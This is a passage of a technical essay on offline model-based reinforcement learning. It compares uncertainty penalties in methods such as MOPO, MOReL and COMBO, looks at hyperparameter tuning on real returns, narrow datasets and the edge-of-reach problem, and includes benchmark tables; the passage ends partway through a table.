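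With one configuration for all datasets, the mean score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings chosen separately for each dataset. About half of the gain from the full search therefore didn't require tuning the settings for each dataset. When Lu and colleagues added a second configuration, with h = 10 and Λ = 0.5, and took the better of the two on each dataset, the mean rose to 57.8. Choosing the better one again requires returns from the real environment.

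Even the single configuration depends partly on the simulator. Lu and colleagues chose it after using the simulator to study errors on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They held Walker2d out of that analysis as a test, but the 49.0 is an average over all three robots.

### Differences between the papers and the code

Some of the apparent effect of an uncertainty penalty may come from details that the papers leave out. Lu and colleagues found that MOPO's code gives each layer of the dynamics model its own level of weight decay, a form of regularisation. The code also trains the models on log-likelihood but picks the best five by squared error.

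The gaps between paper and code are larger for MOReL. Besides the missing HALT state and the different halting penalty, Lu and colleagues found that the code calculates and tunes the uncertainty threshold differently. The reward function appears to be hard-coded, although the paper describes it as learned. The policy network has two layers of 64 units instead of 32, and it is unclear when the optional first step of copying the logged behaviour applies. MOReL and MOPO also train their policies with different algorithms. Lu and colleagues conclude that MOReL's higher scores could come from how it handles uncertainty or from a better policy optimiser or dynamics model.

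Many earlier model-based methods also had the advantage of copying the termination rule from the real environment, as Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. This rule ends an episode when, for instance, Hopper falls. The learned model then only has to predict the robot's position, and the exact rule determines whether that position counts as a fall. Jackson and colleagues kept this practice to make their results comparable, but they call it unrealistic and advise against it.

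They also rewrote three model-based methods from scratch. On the medium-replay datasets, their scores often differ greatly from the original ones:

| Robot | MOPO: original → rewritten | MOReL: original → rewritten | COMBO: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 53.1 → 69.0 | 40.2 → 65.4 | 55.1 → 54.4 |
| Hopper | 67.5 → 86.3 | 93.6 → 47.4 | 89.5 → 28.1 |
| Walker2d | 39.0 → 11.7 | 49.8 → −0.2 | 56.0 → 76.5 |

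The dataset versions may differ, and the scores of some of the rewritten methods varied by more than 25 points between seeds. Jackson and colleagues say their code matches earlier implementations, but the library they cite for this contains no model-based methods. We therefore can't tell from the table which version is right. The table does show that a 20-point difference between two of these methods is weak evidence that one has the better uncertainty measure.

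### Why tuning with real returns is a problem

In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues object that using online rollouts to choose settings contradicts the main aim of offline learning. They say that MOPO and MOReL were tuned by hand in this way. Yu also led the MOPO paper, so the claim about MOPO is close to a first-hand account.

Some settings are harder to tune offline than others. According to *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the dynamics model can be tuned offline by checking its predictions against held-out transitions. This works for the architecture, learning rate and length of training. The policy has no equivalent test. The paper argues that one of the policy's most important settings, how closely it should follow the logged behaviour, can't realistically be tuned offline, because that would require knowing when the evaluation itself stops being reliable.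 It proposes letting the user adjust this setting while the policy is running. The argument against offline tuning also applies to λ and h, which determine how far the policy can move away from the data.

When λ is tuned on real returns, a benchmark score can also hide errors in the uncertainty estimates. If an ensemble's uncertainty is seven times too small, the search can compensate by choosing a λ about seven times larger. The resulting score is evidence for the tuned penalty as a whole, including the information about the real environment used to choose λ. An offline user would get the same uncertainty estimates without that correction.

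Choosing when to stop training can leak information in the same way. If a policy's real return fluctuates during training, reporting the best checkpoint is another round of tuning against the real environment. Lu and colleagues avoided this by averaging returns over the end of training, and they note that the procedure in some earlier work is unclear.

### COMBO's offline rule

COMBO has no uncertainty penalty, but it has settings of its own. It learns a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s, and discourages high values for simulated transitions. For this it adds β × R to the training loss, where

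R = (average Q on simulated transitions) − (average Q on logged transitions).

R is the conservative regulariser, and β sets its strength. To choose β and several other settings, Yu and colleagues train a policy with each candidate setting and keep the setting with the lowest R. A low value suggests that the method is not overestimating outcomes in unfamiliar situations. On Hopper medium-replay, for example, R was 37.7 with β = 0.5 and 107.2 with β = 5, so this rule selects β = 0.5. In the real environment, β = 0.5 scored 89.5 and β = 5 scored 28.3.

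Yu and colleagues compare these two values of β on nine datasets, and the rule picks the better one every time. Random guessing would do this only once in 512 attempts on average. The rule also picks the better setting in four comparisons of other settings on two of the datasets.

The evidence is still narrow because each of these comparisons has only two candidates, although the search for β also included a value of 1. The text and the table also disagree in places. For Hopper medium-expert, the text recommends β = 5, but the table shows a lower R and a better score for β = 0.5.

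R does not estimate the return. On Walker2d medium-expert, a candidate with an R of −788 scored only 10.3, while one with an R of 6.5 on HalfCheetah medium-expert scored 90.0. R can at best compare candidates on the same dataset, and a method could lower it by assigning very low values to all simulated data. Users can't judge from R whether the winning policy is good enough to deploy.

COMBO's tuning was also not completely offline. Yu and colleagues took the rollout lengths from MOPO's defaults, and MOPO's search had used real performance.

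### Scores when only a few policies can be tried

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirmed in experiments that offline algorithms are not robust to the choice of hyperparameters. A score from the best setting can therefore be misleading, because finding that setting may take more real-world tests than are practical. Someone may be able to test three policies on a real robot but not thirty.

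Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting the expected best score for each number of policies tried. Suppose three settings lead to scores of 10, 50 and 90. If we try one at random, we can expect 50. If we try two and keep the better one, we get 50 in one case out of three and 90 in the other two, or about 77 on average. We have to try all three to be sure of getting 90, the score a paper would normally report.

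They applied this to published results on Hopper from a different benchmark, NeoRL. The scores are unscaled returns:

| Method | 1 policy tried | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

Behavioural cloning, which copies the logged actions, was the best choice with up to three tries. CQL, an offline method without a dynamics model, overtook it only with more tries. The original experiments tested only three settings for behavioural cloning.

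None of MOPO's 30 settings produced a useful policy, so even unlimited access to the simulator would not have found one that worked among them. We can't tell from the table whether the uncertainty measure, the dynamics model or something else caused the failure.

Jackson and colleagues made the test more realistic by counting individual episodes. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from the ranges in the original papers. They then simulated 500 tuning sessions, each with eight of the 20 policies. In each session, an algorithm repeatedly picks a policy and runs it for one episode, whose return may be above or below the policy's average by chance. The score after any number of episodes is the true average return of the policy that looks best at that point.

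The test used nine D4RL datasets, six of which involve tasks other than walking or running, such as manipulating a pen or navigating a maze. On those six, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked higher than sixth out of ten methods and never beat behavioural cloning, however many episodes the tuning used. Within D4RL, the original papers had tested all three methods only on locomotion tasks, so their search ranges may not suit other tasks.

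The policy optimiser is also partly responsible for poor scores on new tasks. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's dynamics model with the optimiser from a stronger method. The combination beat the existing model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Poor scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimates are poor.

Jackson and colleagues also found that a little more testing can lead to a worse choice of policy. Some policies trained on Hopper medium had a lower average return than the best ones but occasionally produced an exceptional episode, which can make them look best in the first few trials. A few trials in the real environment therefore may not identify the right λ.

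### Choosing settings from the data alone

The remaining option is to estimate each policy's return without running it. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* ranks policies by statistics computed from the logged data, and reports that this can work well on several difficult tasks. But *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main estimator's own settings needed online tuning, and that it substantially overestimated returns in several domains.

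Fellows and colleagues use an ensemble of dynamics models instead. Their method, SOReL, first tunes the dynamics model using the posterior information loss, which measures how far the ensemble's predictions are from the true dynamics. They estimate this loss from the logged data. SOReL then runs each candidate policy in the different models and uses the median return as the prediction for that policy. If five models predict returns of 80, 90, 95, 100 and 140, the prediction is 95, and the spread indicates how far to trust it. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same approach to tune other offline algorithms.

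Fellows and colleagues report that, on standard simulated robots, the average error of SOReL's predictions was less than a quarter of the earlier estimator's. TOReL, which used no real episodes, matched or beat the tuning procedure of Jackson and colleagues. This is the best evidence so far that tuning without the simulator is possible.

However, this check can also fail when all the models share an error. If every model wrongly predicts that Hopper can fly, the predicted return will be high, and the small spread between their predictions will make it look reliable.

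## What happens on narrow datasets

Uncertainty penalties have had some of their worst results on narrow datasets, which record only one or two ways of behaving. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, while a policy that copied the data scored 111.9. Lu and colleagues fixed much of that failure by changing the settings, including the penalty weight. But penalty-based methods have also failed on narrow data from other tasks, where the weight probably explains only part of the failure.

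### What a model can't learn from narrow data

A dataset is narrow if it comes from one or two policies that do much the same thing whenever they reach the same state. D4RL's medium and expert datasets each come from one policy, and its medium-expert datasets come from two. Researchers disagree about which datasets count as narrow. In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues classify medium-expert data as narrow, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* classifies the same data as having moderate coverage.

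Narrow data could hurt in two ways. The more obvious is that the model learns little about what other actions would do. Suppose Hopper's lean after one step is 1.2 × lean − 0.5 × torque, and the logged policy always sets the torque to 0.8 × lean. In every logged transition, the next lean is then 0.8 × the current lean. The true rule fits these data perfectly, but so does a rule in which torque has no effect, and both would fit any further data from the same policy equally well. At a lean of 10 degrees with no torque, the true next lean is 12 degrees, but the rule without a torque effect predicts 8.

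Ensemble members may also learn the same wrong rule. Their random starting weights should normally make their predictions for the untried torque differ, but weight decay, which MOPO's code uses, favours small coefficients. With a little weight decay and enough training, every member in this example would end up near 0.49 × lean + 0.39 × torque, so their disagreement would be close to zero. That rule fits the data but gets the direction of the torque's effect wrong, and it predicts a lean of 4.9 degrees instead of 12.

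For neural dynamics models, this second effect is only a hypothesis, and one small experiment is evidence against it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes a game with two levers in which the logged policy only pulled one. An ensemble trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times more on the untried lever's payout than on the other's, so a penalty would have worked as intended. However, two separate levers are a much simpler case than torques that vary smoothly with a robot's state.

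### Medium and medium-expert data

The table shows scores on D4RL's six medium and medium-expert datasets. The first three columns come from the MOPO paper by Yu and colleagues, and the last two from Lu and colleagues, who reran MOPO with its original settings and then searched for better ones. MBPO trains in the learned model without a penalty.

| Dataset | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | MOPO, rerun | MOPO, retuned |
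|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Hopper medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 97.1 |
| Average | 37.6 | 19.9 | 36.6 | 33.7 | 83.6 |

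MOPO beat MBPO on five of the six datasets, so the penalty usually helped, but on average MOPO did no better than imitation. On the three medium-replay datasets, which are more varied, MOPO averaged 53 and imitation averaged 21.

The exception is Hopper medium-expert, where the penalty seems to have lowered scores. MBPO's scores there varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 34.5 over six seeds) that the gap falls just short of statistical significance. BRAC-v, which has no dynamics model and penalises a policy for departing from the logged behaviour, also did badly on this dataset, scoring 0.8.

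MOPO's score is still hard to reconcile with its theory. If the uncertainty had covered the model's errors and stayed small on the logged behaviour, MOPO should have done about as well as the policies that produced the data, and half of the data came from an expert. So either one of these conditions failed or training did not find the best policy under the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states more generally that MOPO often can't recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

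Yu and colleagues suspected that the lack of variety in the medium datasets' actions makes it harder to learn a model that generalises well. They did not test this explanation, in which the problem lies with the model rather than the penalty.

Retuning raised the average score on these six datasets by 50 points, compared with 19 on the medium-replay datasets, which suggests that the settings were a large part of the problem. On Hopper medium-expert, Lu and colleagues kept MOPO's own uncertainty measure, max aleatoric, but used a λ of 39 instead of 1, rollouts of 43 steps instead of 5, and 12 models instead of 7. On Walker2d medium, they used the ensemble standard deviation, a λ of 5.3, rollouts of 14 steps and 8 models. Yu and colleagues had tried no λ above 5, so they could not have found the setting that worked on Hopper medium-expert.

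An ensemble and an uncertainty measure like MOPO's were therefore good enough for an expert-level score on that dataset. But a λ of 39 may work mainly by keeping the policy close to the logged gait, in which case the method resembles imitation. Imitation also scored slightly higher than the retuned 105.8, and it needed no penalty weight or search in the real environment.

NEUBAY, a newer method introduced in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, gives similar evidence. It trains 100 models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset, but it normally does not penalize the reward. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage but on only 3 of 15 narrow ones. Adding a penalty raised its score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8, so the disagreement contained useful information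 about a narrow dataset. On HalfCheetah medium, however, NEUBAY with a penalty still fell short of the best method. The datasets that benefited most also needed different penalty weights, and the researchers tuned their method in the real environment.

### Human and expert demonstrations

Adroit, the D4RL tasks for a simulated robotic hand, includes demonstrations by humans and experts. Lu and colleagues compared MOPO with CQL, which has no dynamics model, on twirling a pen and hammering a nail. On the expert pen data, MOPO scored 15.1 with the best of its original settings and 50.6 after retuning, while CQL scored 107.0. On the expert hammer data, the scores were 6.2, 23.3 and 86.7, in the same order. Scores were lower on the human demonstrations, but the ranking was the same. Retuned MOPO beat CQL only on hammer data that came partly from an imitation policy, by 5.2 to 2.1.

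These results provide little evidence about uncertainty on its own. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dynamics models may not have captured the tasks' sparse rewards. A model that can't predict when a reward arrives will mislead the policy even if its uncertainty about the hand's motion is accurate.

A door-opening task for a robot arm gives a better comparison, because only the data change. In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues trained policies from camera images, with a reward only when the door opened. They compared COMBO with LOMPO, Rafailov and colleagues' extension of MOPO to images, and with an image version of MBPO, which has no penalty.

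| Door data | MBPO for images | LOMPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert only | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |

With medium-expert data, the agent always opened the door when trained with the penalty and never did when trained without it. With expert data alone, LOMPO failed completely. COMBO succeeded with the same type of model, so a poor model can't fully explain LOMPO's failure. COMBO assigns lower values to simulated transitions, which favours behaviour found in the dataset without requiring an uncertainty estimate.

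Penalties can work on expert data, despite the door result. In the same paper, LOMPO scored 55.6 on expert data for a simulated walker seen through a camera, while the version of MBPO for images scored 13.2 and COMBO scored 61.1. LOMPO measures uncertainty by the variance of log-likelihoods, which ranked errors poorly on D4RL, so a different measure might have done better on the door.

### When the task changes but the data don't

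Whether a dataset is narrow also depends on the task. The data for the ant-angle task cover the whole training run of a four-legged robot that was learning to run forward, so they contain many kinds of behaviour. But they contain less about running sideways. Yu and colleagues tested how far MOPO could turn the robot by rewarding it for running at steeper angles. The table gives unscaled returns:

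| Heading | Average logged episode | Best logged episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

MOPO still did far better than the average logged episode at 45°, but only matched it at 60°. Its returns at 60° had a standard deviation of 1,104, so some runs may have learned a useful policy while others failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise to tasks that require states completely outside the data.

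The test doesn't show why. The model may have been wrong about turning, or the penalty may have kept the robot away from turns that the model predicted correctly. The paper lists only one setting for ant-angle (λ = 2 and rollouts of 25 steps), so a different weight might also have worked better at the steeper angles.

### Benchmarks built to be narrow

Real operating data may be even narrower than D4RL's, because the people who run a turbine or a factory avoid actions that could damage it. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built the *NeoRL* benchmark to reproduce this narrowness. They saved policies that earned about 25%, 50% and 75% of an expert's return, and recorded each dataset with three policies of similar quality. For most tasks, they added noise to the actions about 20% of the time. The 51 datasets cover the three D4RL robots, industrial control, share trading and energy storage in buildings.

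MOPO beat imitation on only 13 of the 51 datasets, even though Qin and colleagues chose its settings by testing policies in the real environment. They also trained policies in a learned model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This approach beat imitation on 15 datasets with no safeguard, and on 29 when they penalised the policy for departing from an imitation of the logged behaviour.

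The next table shows results averaged over the three robots, using the datasets with 999 episodes. I rescaled the returns so that 0 matches NeoRL's random policy and 100 matches its expert.

| Data quality | Imitation | PPO in the model, no safeguard | MOPO | PPO in the model, kept close to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 15 | 26 | 34 |
| Medium | 49 | 8 | 27 | 58 |
| High | 72 | 13 | 17 | 69 |

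Imitation improved with the quality of the data, but MOPO did worst on the high-quality data. The contrast was sharpest on HalfCheetah, where MOPO had the best return of any method on the medium data (7,958, against 6,077 for imitation) but only 2,857 on the high-quality data, against 9,136 for imitation. MOPO's return was still only 1,335 on a larger high-quality dataset of 9,999 episodes. A lack of variety in the data would explain this, because extra episodes from the same policies add little information about actions those policies don't take.

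Qin and colleagues suggest that better policies produce less varied data, which could bias the model. They add that MOPO may need more careful tuning of λ and the rollout length. The results for PPO suggest that the learned models were still useful near the data. On medium-quality data, the version of PPO that stayed close to the logged behaviour beat imitation by 9 points, mostly because of Hopper. Comparing PPO with MOPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, though, because MOPO also uses a different policy optimiser and does not start from an imitation policy.

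Newer model-based methods do much better on the same robots. Recent papers use a test with three robots, three levels of data quality and 1,000 episodes per dataset, as described in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026). On this test, *VIPO* (2025), which penalises inconsistency in the value function, averages 73.3, and NEUBAY averages 64.7. The policies that recorded the data earned only about half of the expert's return on average, so a learned model can help a policy improve on narrow data. But *VIPO* takes its MOPO scores from the original NeoRL paper, so some of the apparent progress since MOPO may come from better tuning.

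NEUBAY's results also show that a penalty can hurt performance on narrow data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports the effect of adding a penalty to NEUBAY at four different weights. The average score on the nine NeoRL datasets fell at every weight, to 61.5 with the smallest and 42.5 with the largest. The comparison somewhat favors NEUBAY without a penalty, because the researchers tuned its other settings that way. Even without a penalty, NEUBAY used disagreement to end its rollouts.

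*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the benchmark, with extremely conservative data like those from deployed control systems, delayed action effects, and outside disturbances. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports results on the seven NeoRL-2 tasks. The logged data average 61 and imitation averages 62. MOBILE, which penalises disagreement between the values that different dynamics models imply, averages 33 and beats the logged data on only two tasks. RAMBO, which trains its model to be pessimistic instead of measuring uncertainty, averages −38, mainly because of one extremely low score.

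We can't attribute these scores to narrow data alone. A model that sees only the current state can't predict the delayed effect of an earlier action, even if its training data is varied. Methods without a dynamics model also scored poorly on some of the tasks. On the blood sugar control task, MOBILE scored 9 and CQL scored 11, while the logged data scored 74.

### Poor model, poor uncertainty or wrong weight?

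A wrong penalty weight is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since changing the settings turned failure into near-expert performance on Hopper medium-expert. Adding a suitable penalty to NEUBAY had a similar effect on Hopper medium. But on NeoRL's Hopper task, none of the 30 settings in Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's analysis gave MOPO a useful policy. Either the right setting was outside the range searched, as it was for Yu and colleagues, or the failure had another cause.

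A learned model is almost always poor for actions that the data don't contain, so the method has to keep the policy away from them. COMBO did this on the door task, and the PPO method did it on much of NeoRL, both with learned models. Their success suggests that the models were accurate enough near the data, and that MOPO and LOMPO failed partly because their penalties did not keep the policy close to it.

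The hypothesis that ensemble members agree on the same mistakes is the least tested of the three. Lu and colleagues average their correlations over narrow and varied datasets, so a problem that occurs only on the narrow ones could go unnoticed. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training ensembles on narrow and varied data for the same robot, replaying their imagined transitions in the simulator, and counting the large errors that come with low disagreement. If narrow data produced many more of these errors, a larger λ would not reliably fix the problem, because it adds almost nothing to the penalty where the measured uncertainty is close to zero.

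## Whether better uncertainty gives better policies

On the simulated robots, a more accurate uncertainty measure would probably improve the policies only a little. When Yu and colleagues gave MOPO the model's true error to use as its penalty, the return rose by 9% on one task and fell by 5% on another. On tasks that required new behaviour, removing the penalty lowered returns far more. But penalties also seem to help for a reason unrelated to model error. Short rollouts can ruin the policy's value estimates even when the model is perfect, and a penalty makes the policy less likely to visit the states where this happens. Several methods that address this problem differently score about as well as the best penalised ones.

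### MOPO with the true error as its penalty

For this test, Yu and colleagues used the simulator to measure the distance between each predicted next state and the true one, and subtracted that distance from the reward. The result gives an idea of what a perfect measure of model error would be worth. The table gives unscaled returns, with standard deviations across six seeds:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah mixed | Walker2d mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
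|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| Predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Disagreement here is the largest distance between any one model's mean prediction and the average of all the models' mean predictions. Yu and colleagues could not get the true error from the simulator for Walker2d or ant-angle.

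On HalfCheetah mixed, using the true model error as the penalty instead of MOPO's uncertainty measure raised the return by 578, or about 5 points on the D4RL scale. Lu and colleagues later gained about as much on this dataset by changing MOPO's settings and using ordinary ensemble variance as the measure. Training with no penalty gave the same average return as training with MOPO's measure, but the returns varied much more between seeds.

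On the jumping task, using the true error as the penalty did slightly worse than using MOPO's measure. The penalty weight, λ, may be one reason. The paper lists one λ per task, which is 1 for both of these tasks, and doesn't mention tuning it separately for the true error, which may typically be larger or smaller than the predicted spread. The true error is also only a proxy for the effect of an error on the return, which is what MOPO's theory needs.

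The best evidence that some penalty is needed comes from ant-angle, where the return was 2,531 with MOPO's penalty and 19 without one. The jumping result is less clear because the unpenalised returns varied so much that their difference from MOPO's is not statistically significant. MBPO, which also has no penalty, scored 2,971 on the jumping task.

Both results with the true error come from one robot, HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end when it falls. On the jumping and ant-angle tasks, Yu and colleagues also used random actions in the rollouts, because this worked better than using the policy's own actions. A policy has less opportunity to steer rollouts towards the model's mistakes when it doesn't choose the actions, so the jumping task may understate the value of an accurate measure.

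### Failure with a perfect model

If model error were the only problem, these methods should work best with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty for model uncertainty becomes zero, and the methods that rely on one all reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares its scores with those of MOBILE, a strong penalised method, using a learned model:

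| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty (MOBILE) | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
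| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 |

With perfect dynamics, five of the nine scores fell below 20, although two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also made MOPO's model gradually more accurate by blending its predictions with the correct ones. MOPO failed as the model improved, even though they tuned λ over values from 1 to 200.

The cause lies in how SAC learns its value function Q(s, a). For each stored transition, it makes the update

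Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state s′. The update corrects the value at s and relies on the value at s′. This works if other transitions start from s′, because the algorithm then corrects that value too. But some states can occur only at the very end of a rollout, so no transition ever starts from them. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it from a logged state in k steps, where k is the rollout length, but no policy can reach it sooner.

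Suppose that Hopper's logged data contain leans of up to 10 degrees, that the lean can change by at most 2 degrees a step, and that rollouts last 5 steps. A lean of 20 degrees can occur only in the last state of a rollout. The algorithm never simulates an action from that state, so it never learns that the robot falls. If the state's true value is 30, the network's estimate might still be 500. With a reward of 3 per step and γ = 0.99, the update sets the previous state's value to 3 + 0.99 × 500, or 498. The logged state where the rollout began, five steps before the 20-degree lean, still gets a value of about 490.

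The policy then makes the problem worse. It is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it learns to lean forward, and more rollouts end at the overrated state. Because one network represents all the values, raising the values near the edge can also raise the value at the edge, and the next updates use that higher value.

Sims and colleagues also observed this growth with learned models. On Walker2d medium-expert, training without a penalty pushed the value estimates above 10 billion. The simulated rewards averaged 3.96 a step, which corresponds to a value of about 400 at γ = 0.99. These rewards matched those under the true dynamics, so inflated rewards don't explain the large value estimates.

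Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a toy experiment with no model error. A point moves around a plane, and its next state is s + a. Full episodes last 30 steps, but they cut the rollouts to 10. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which affected only 0.4% of the states over training, the policy learned the task.

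The test with perfect dynamics is somewhat artificial, since someone with a perfect model would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps. But rollouts from learned models are normally short, so the same failure can occur alongside any harm from model error.

### Pessimistic values instead of a penalty

Sims and colleagues propose a method called RAVL, which has no penalty for model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update:

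Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ × minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions diverse. Their estimates tend to be similar at states where they were trained and to differ at edge-of-reach states, so the minimum is low where the estimates are unreliable. If ten estimates for the 20-degree lean range from −50 to 500, the update uses −50, and training does not push the policy to lean.

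On the nine datasets in the table, RAVL averages 96.0 with the true dynamics and 93.8 with a learned model. RAVL ignores model uncertainty but still came within 3 points of MOBILE. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work mainly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the models are also uncertain, so penalizing uncertainty discourages the policy from visiting them.

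RAVL's scores are good evidence that model error is not the main obstacle on these datasets, but the evidence about why MOPO's penalty works is weaker. The linear correlation between that penalty and the variance of RAVL's value functions was 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Even on Hopper mixed, a linear fit explains only about a quarter of the variation.

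Model error also does harm in some cases. Lu and colleagues found policies that earned much more in the learned model than in the real environment. A perfect model would give the same return as the real environment, so the gap must come from model error. In tests on camera images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty for model disagreement alongside RAVL's pessimistic values because it improved performance. They acknowledge that the models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate and that the two problems may occur together elsewhere.

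The edge-of-reach problem may also explain why using the true error added so little in MOPO's test. The true error is usually large far from the data, so penalising it also keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states. A rough measure of the error can do this almost as well as a perfect one. The results without a penalty fit this explanation, since HalfCheetah mixed needed no penalty in MOPO's test and perfect dynamics did not hurt performance there.

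### Longer rollouts as a later test

If short rollouts are the problem, longer ones should help even without a penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the analysis of Sims and colleagues and tests this with NEUBAY, which uses ensemble disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout. Over a rollout of H steps, the value of the starting state is

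r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H₋₁ + γᴴQ(final state).

The final Q-value is the part most prone to overestimation. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps, 61% after 50 and less than 1% after 500. Longer rollouts therefore rely more on simulated rewards, which are less biased as long as the model remains accurate.

The researchers compared four thresholds for disagreement. At the 90% threshold, for example, a rollout ends as soon as disagreement is higher than on 90% of the logged transitions. Even a policy that kept to the logged behaviour would then last only about ten steps on average. The average scores were:

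| Share of logged transitions below the threshold | Average on D4RL (12 datasets) | Average on NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |

With a stricter threshold, scores collapsed and value estimates rose far above the returns the policies achieved, as expected under the edge-of-reach explanation. If model error were the main problem, scores should have risen, because a stricter threshold keeps the policy where the models agree. The comparison somewhat favours the loosest threshold, because the researchers used it when tuning NEUBAY's other settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points.

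With the loosest threshold, the longest quarter of rollouts on most of the robot tasks lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Rollouts this long needed a better model than an ordinary network, whose predicted states diverged after about ten steps in a test on HalfCheetah medium-expert. The researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features at every step. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

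With long rollouts, a small penalty made almost no difference on average. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on D4RL without a penalty, 79.8 and 80.4 with the two smallest penalty weights, and 57.4 with the largest. But a penalty helped a lot on some datasets. On Hopper random, for example, it raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2.

The size of the ensemble still mattered. The D4RL average fell from 80.1 with 100 models to 65.9 with 5. More models may improve decisions about when to end a rollout, but they also expose the policy to a wider range of possible dynamics, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

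### One autoregressive model against an ensemble

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) makes the strongest direct claim that better-calibrated uncertainty improves policies. They replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single autoregressive model, which predicts the state variables one at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. For Hopper, it might predict the thigh's angle and then use that angle to predict the thigh's velocity. An ordinary model predicts all variables independently, given the current state and action, so its samples can pair an angle with an inconsistent velocity.

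Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration by checking where each true outcome fell within its predicted distribution. If the predicted distributions are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, 50% below the 50th, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between these percentages and the actual ones, so 0 is perfect. If the errors are Gaussian and only their predicted width is wrong, a KS of 0.16 means the width is off by a factor of two.

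The table gives each model's KS on held-out transitions, followed by the D4RL score of the best policy trained with it:

| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive (KS / score) | Single ordinary model (KS / score) | Ensemble of three (KS / score) |
|---|---|---|---|
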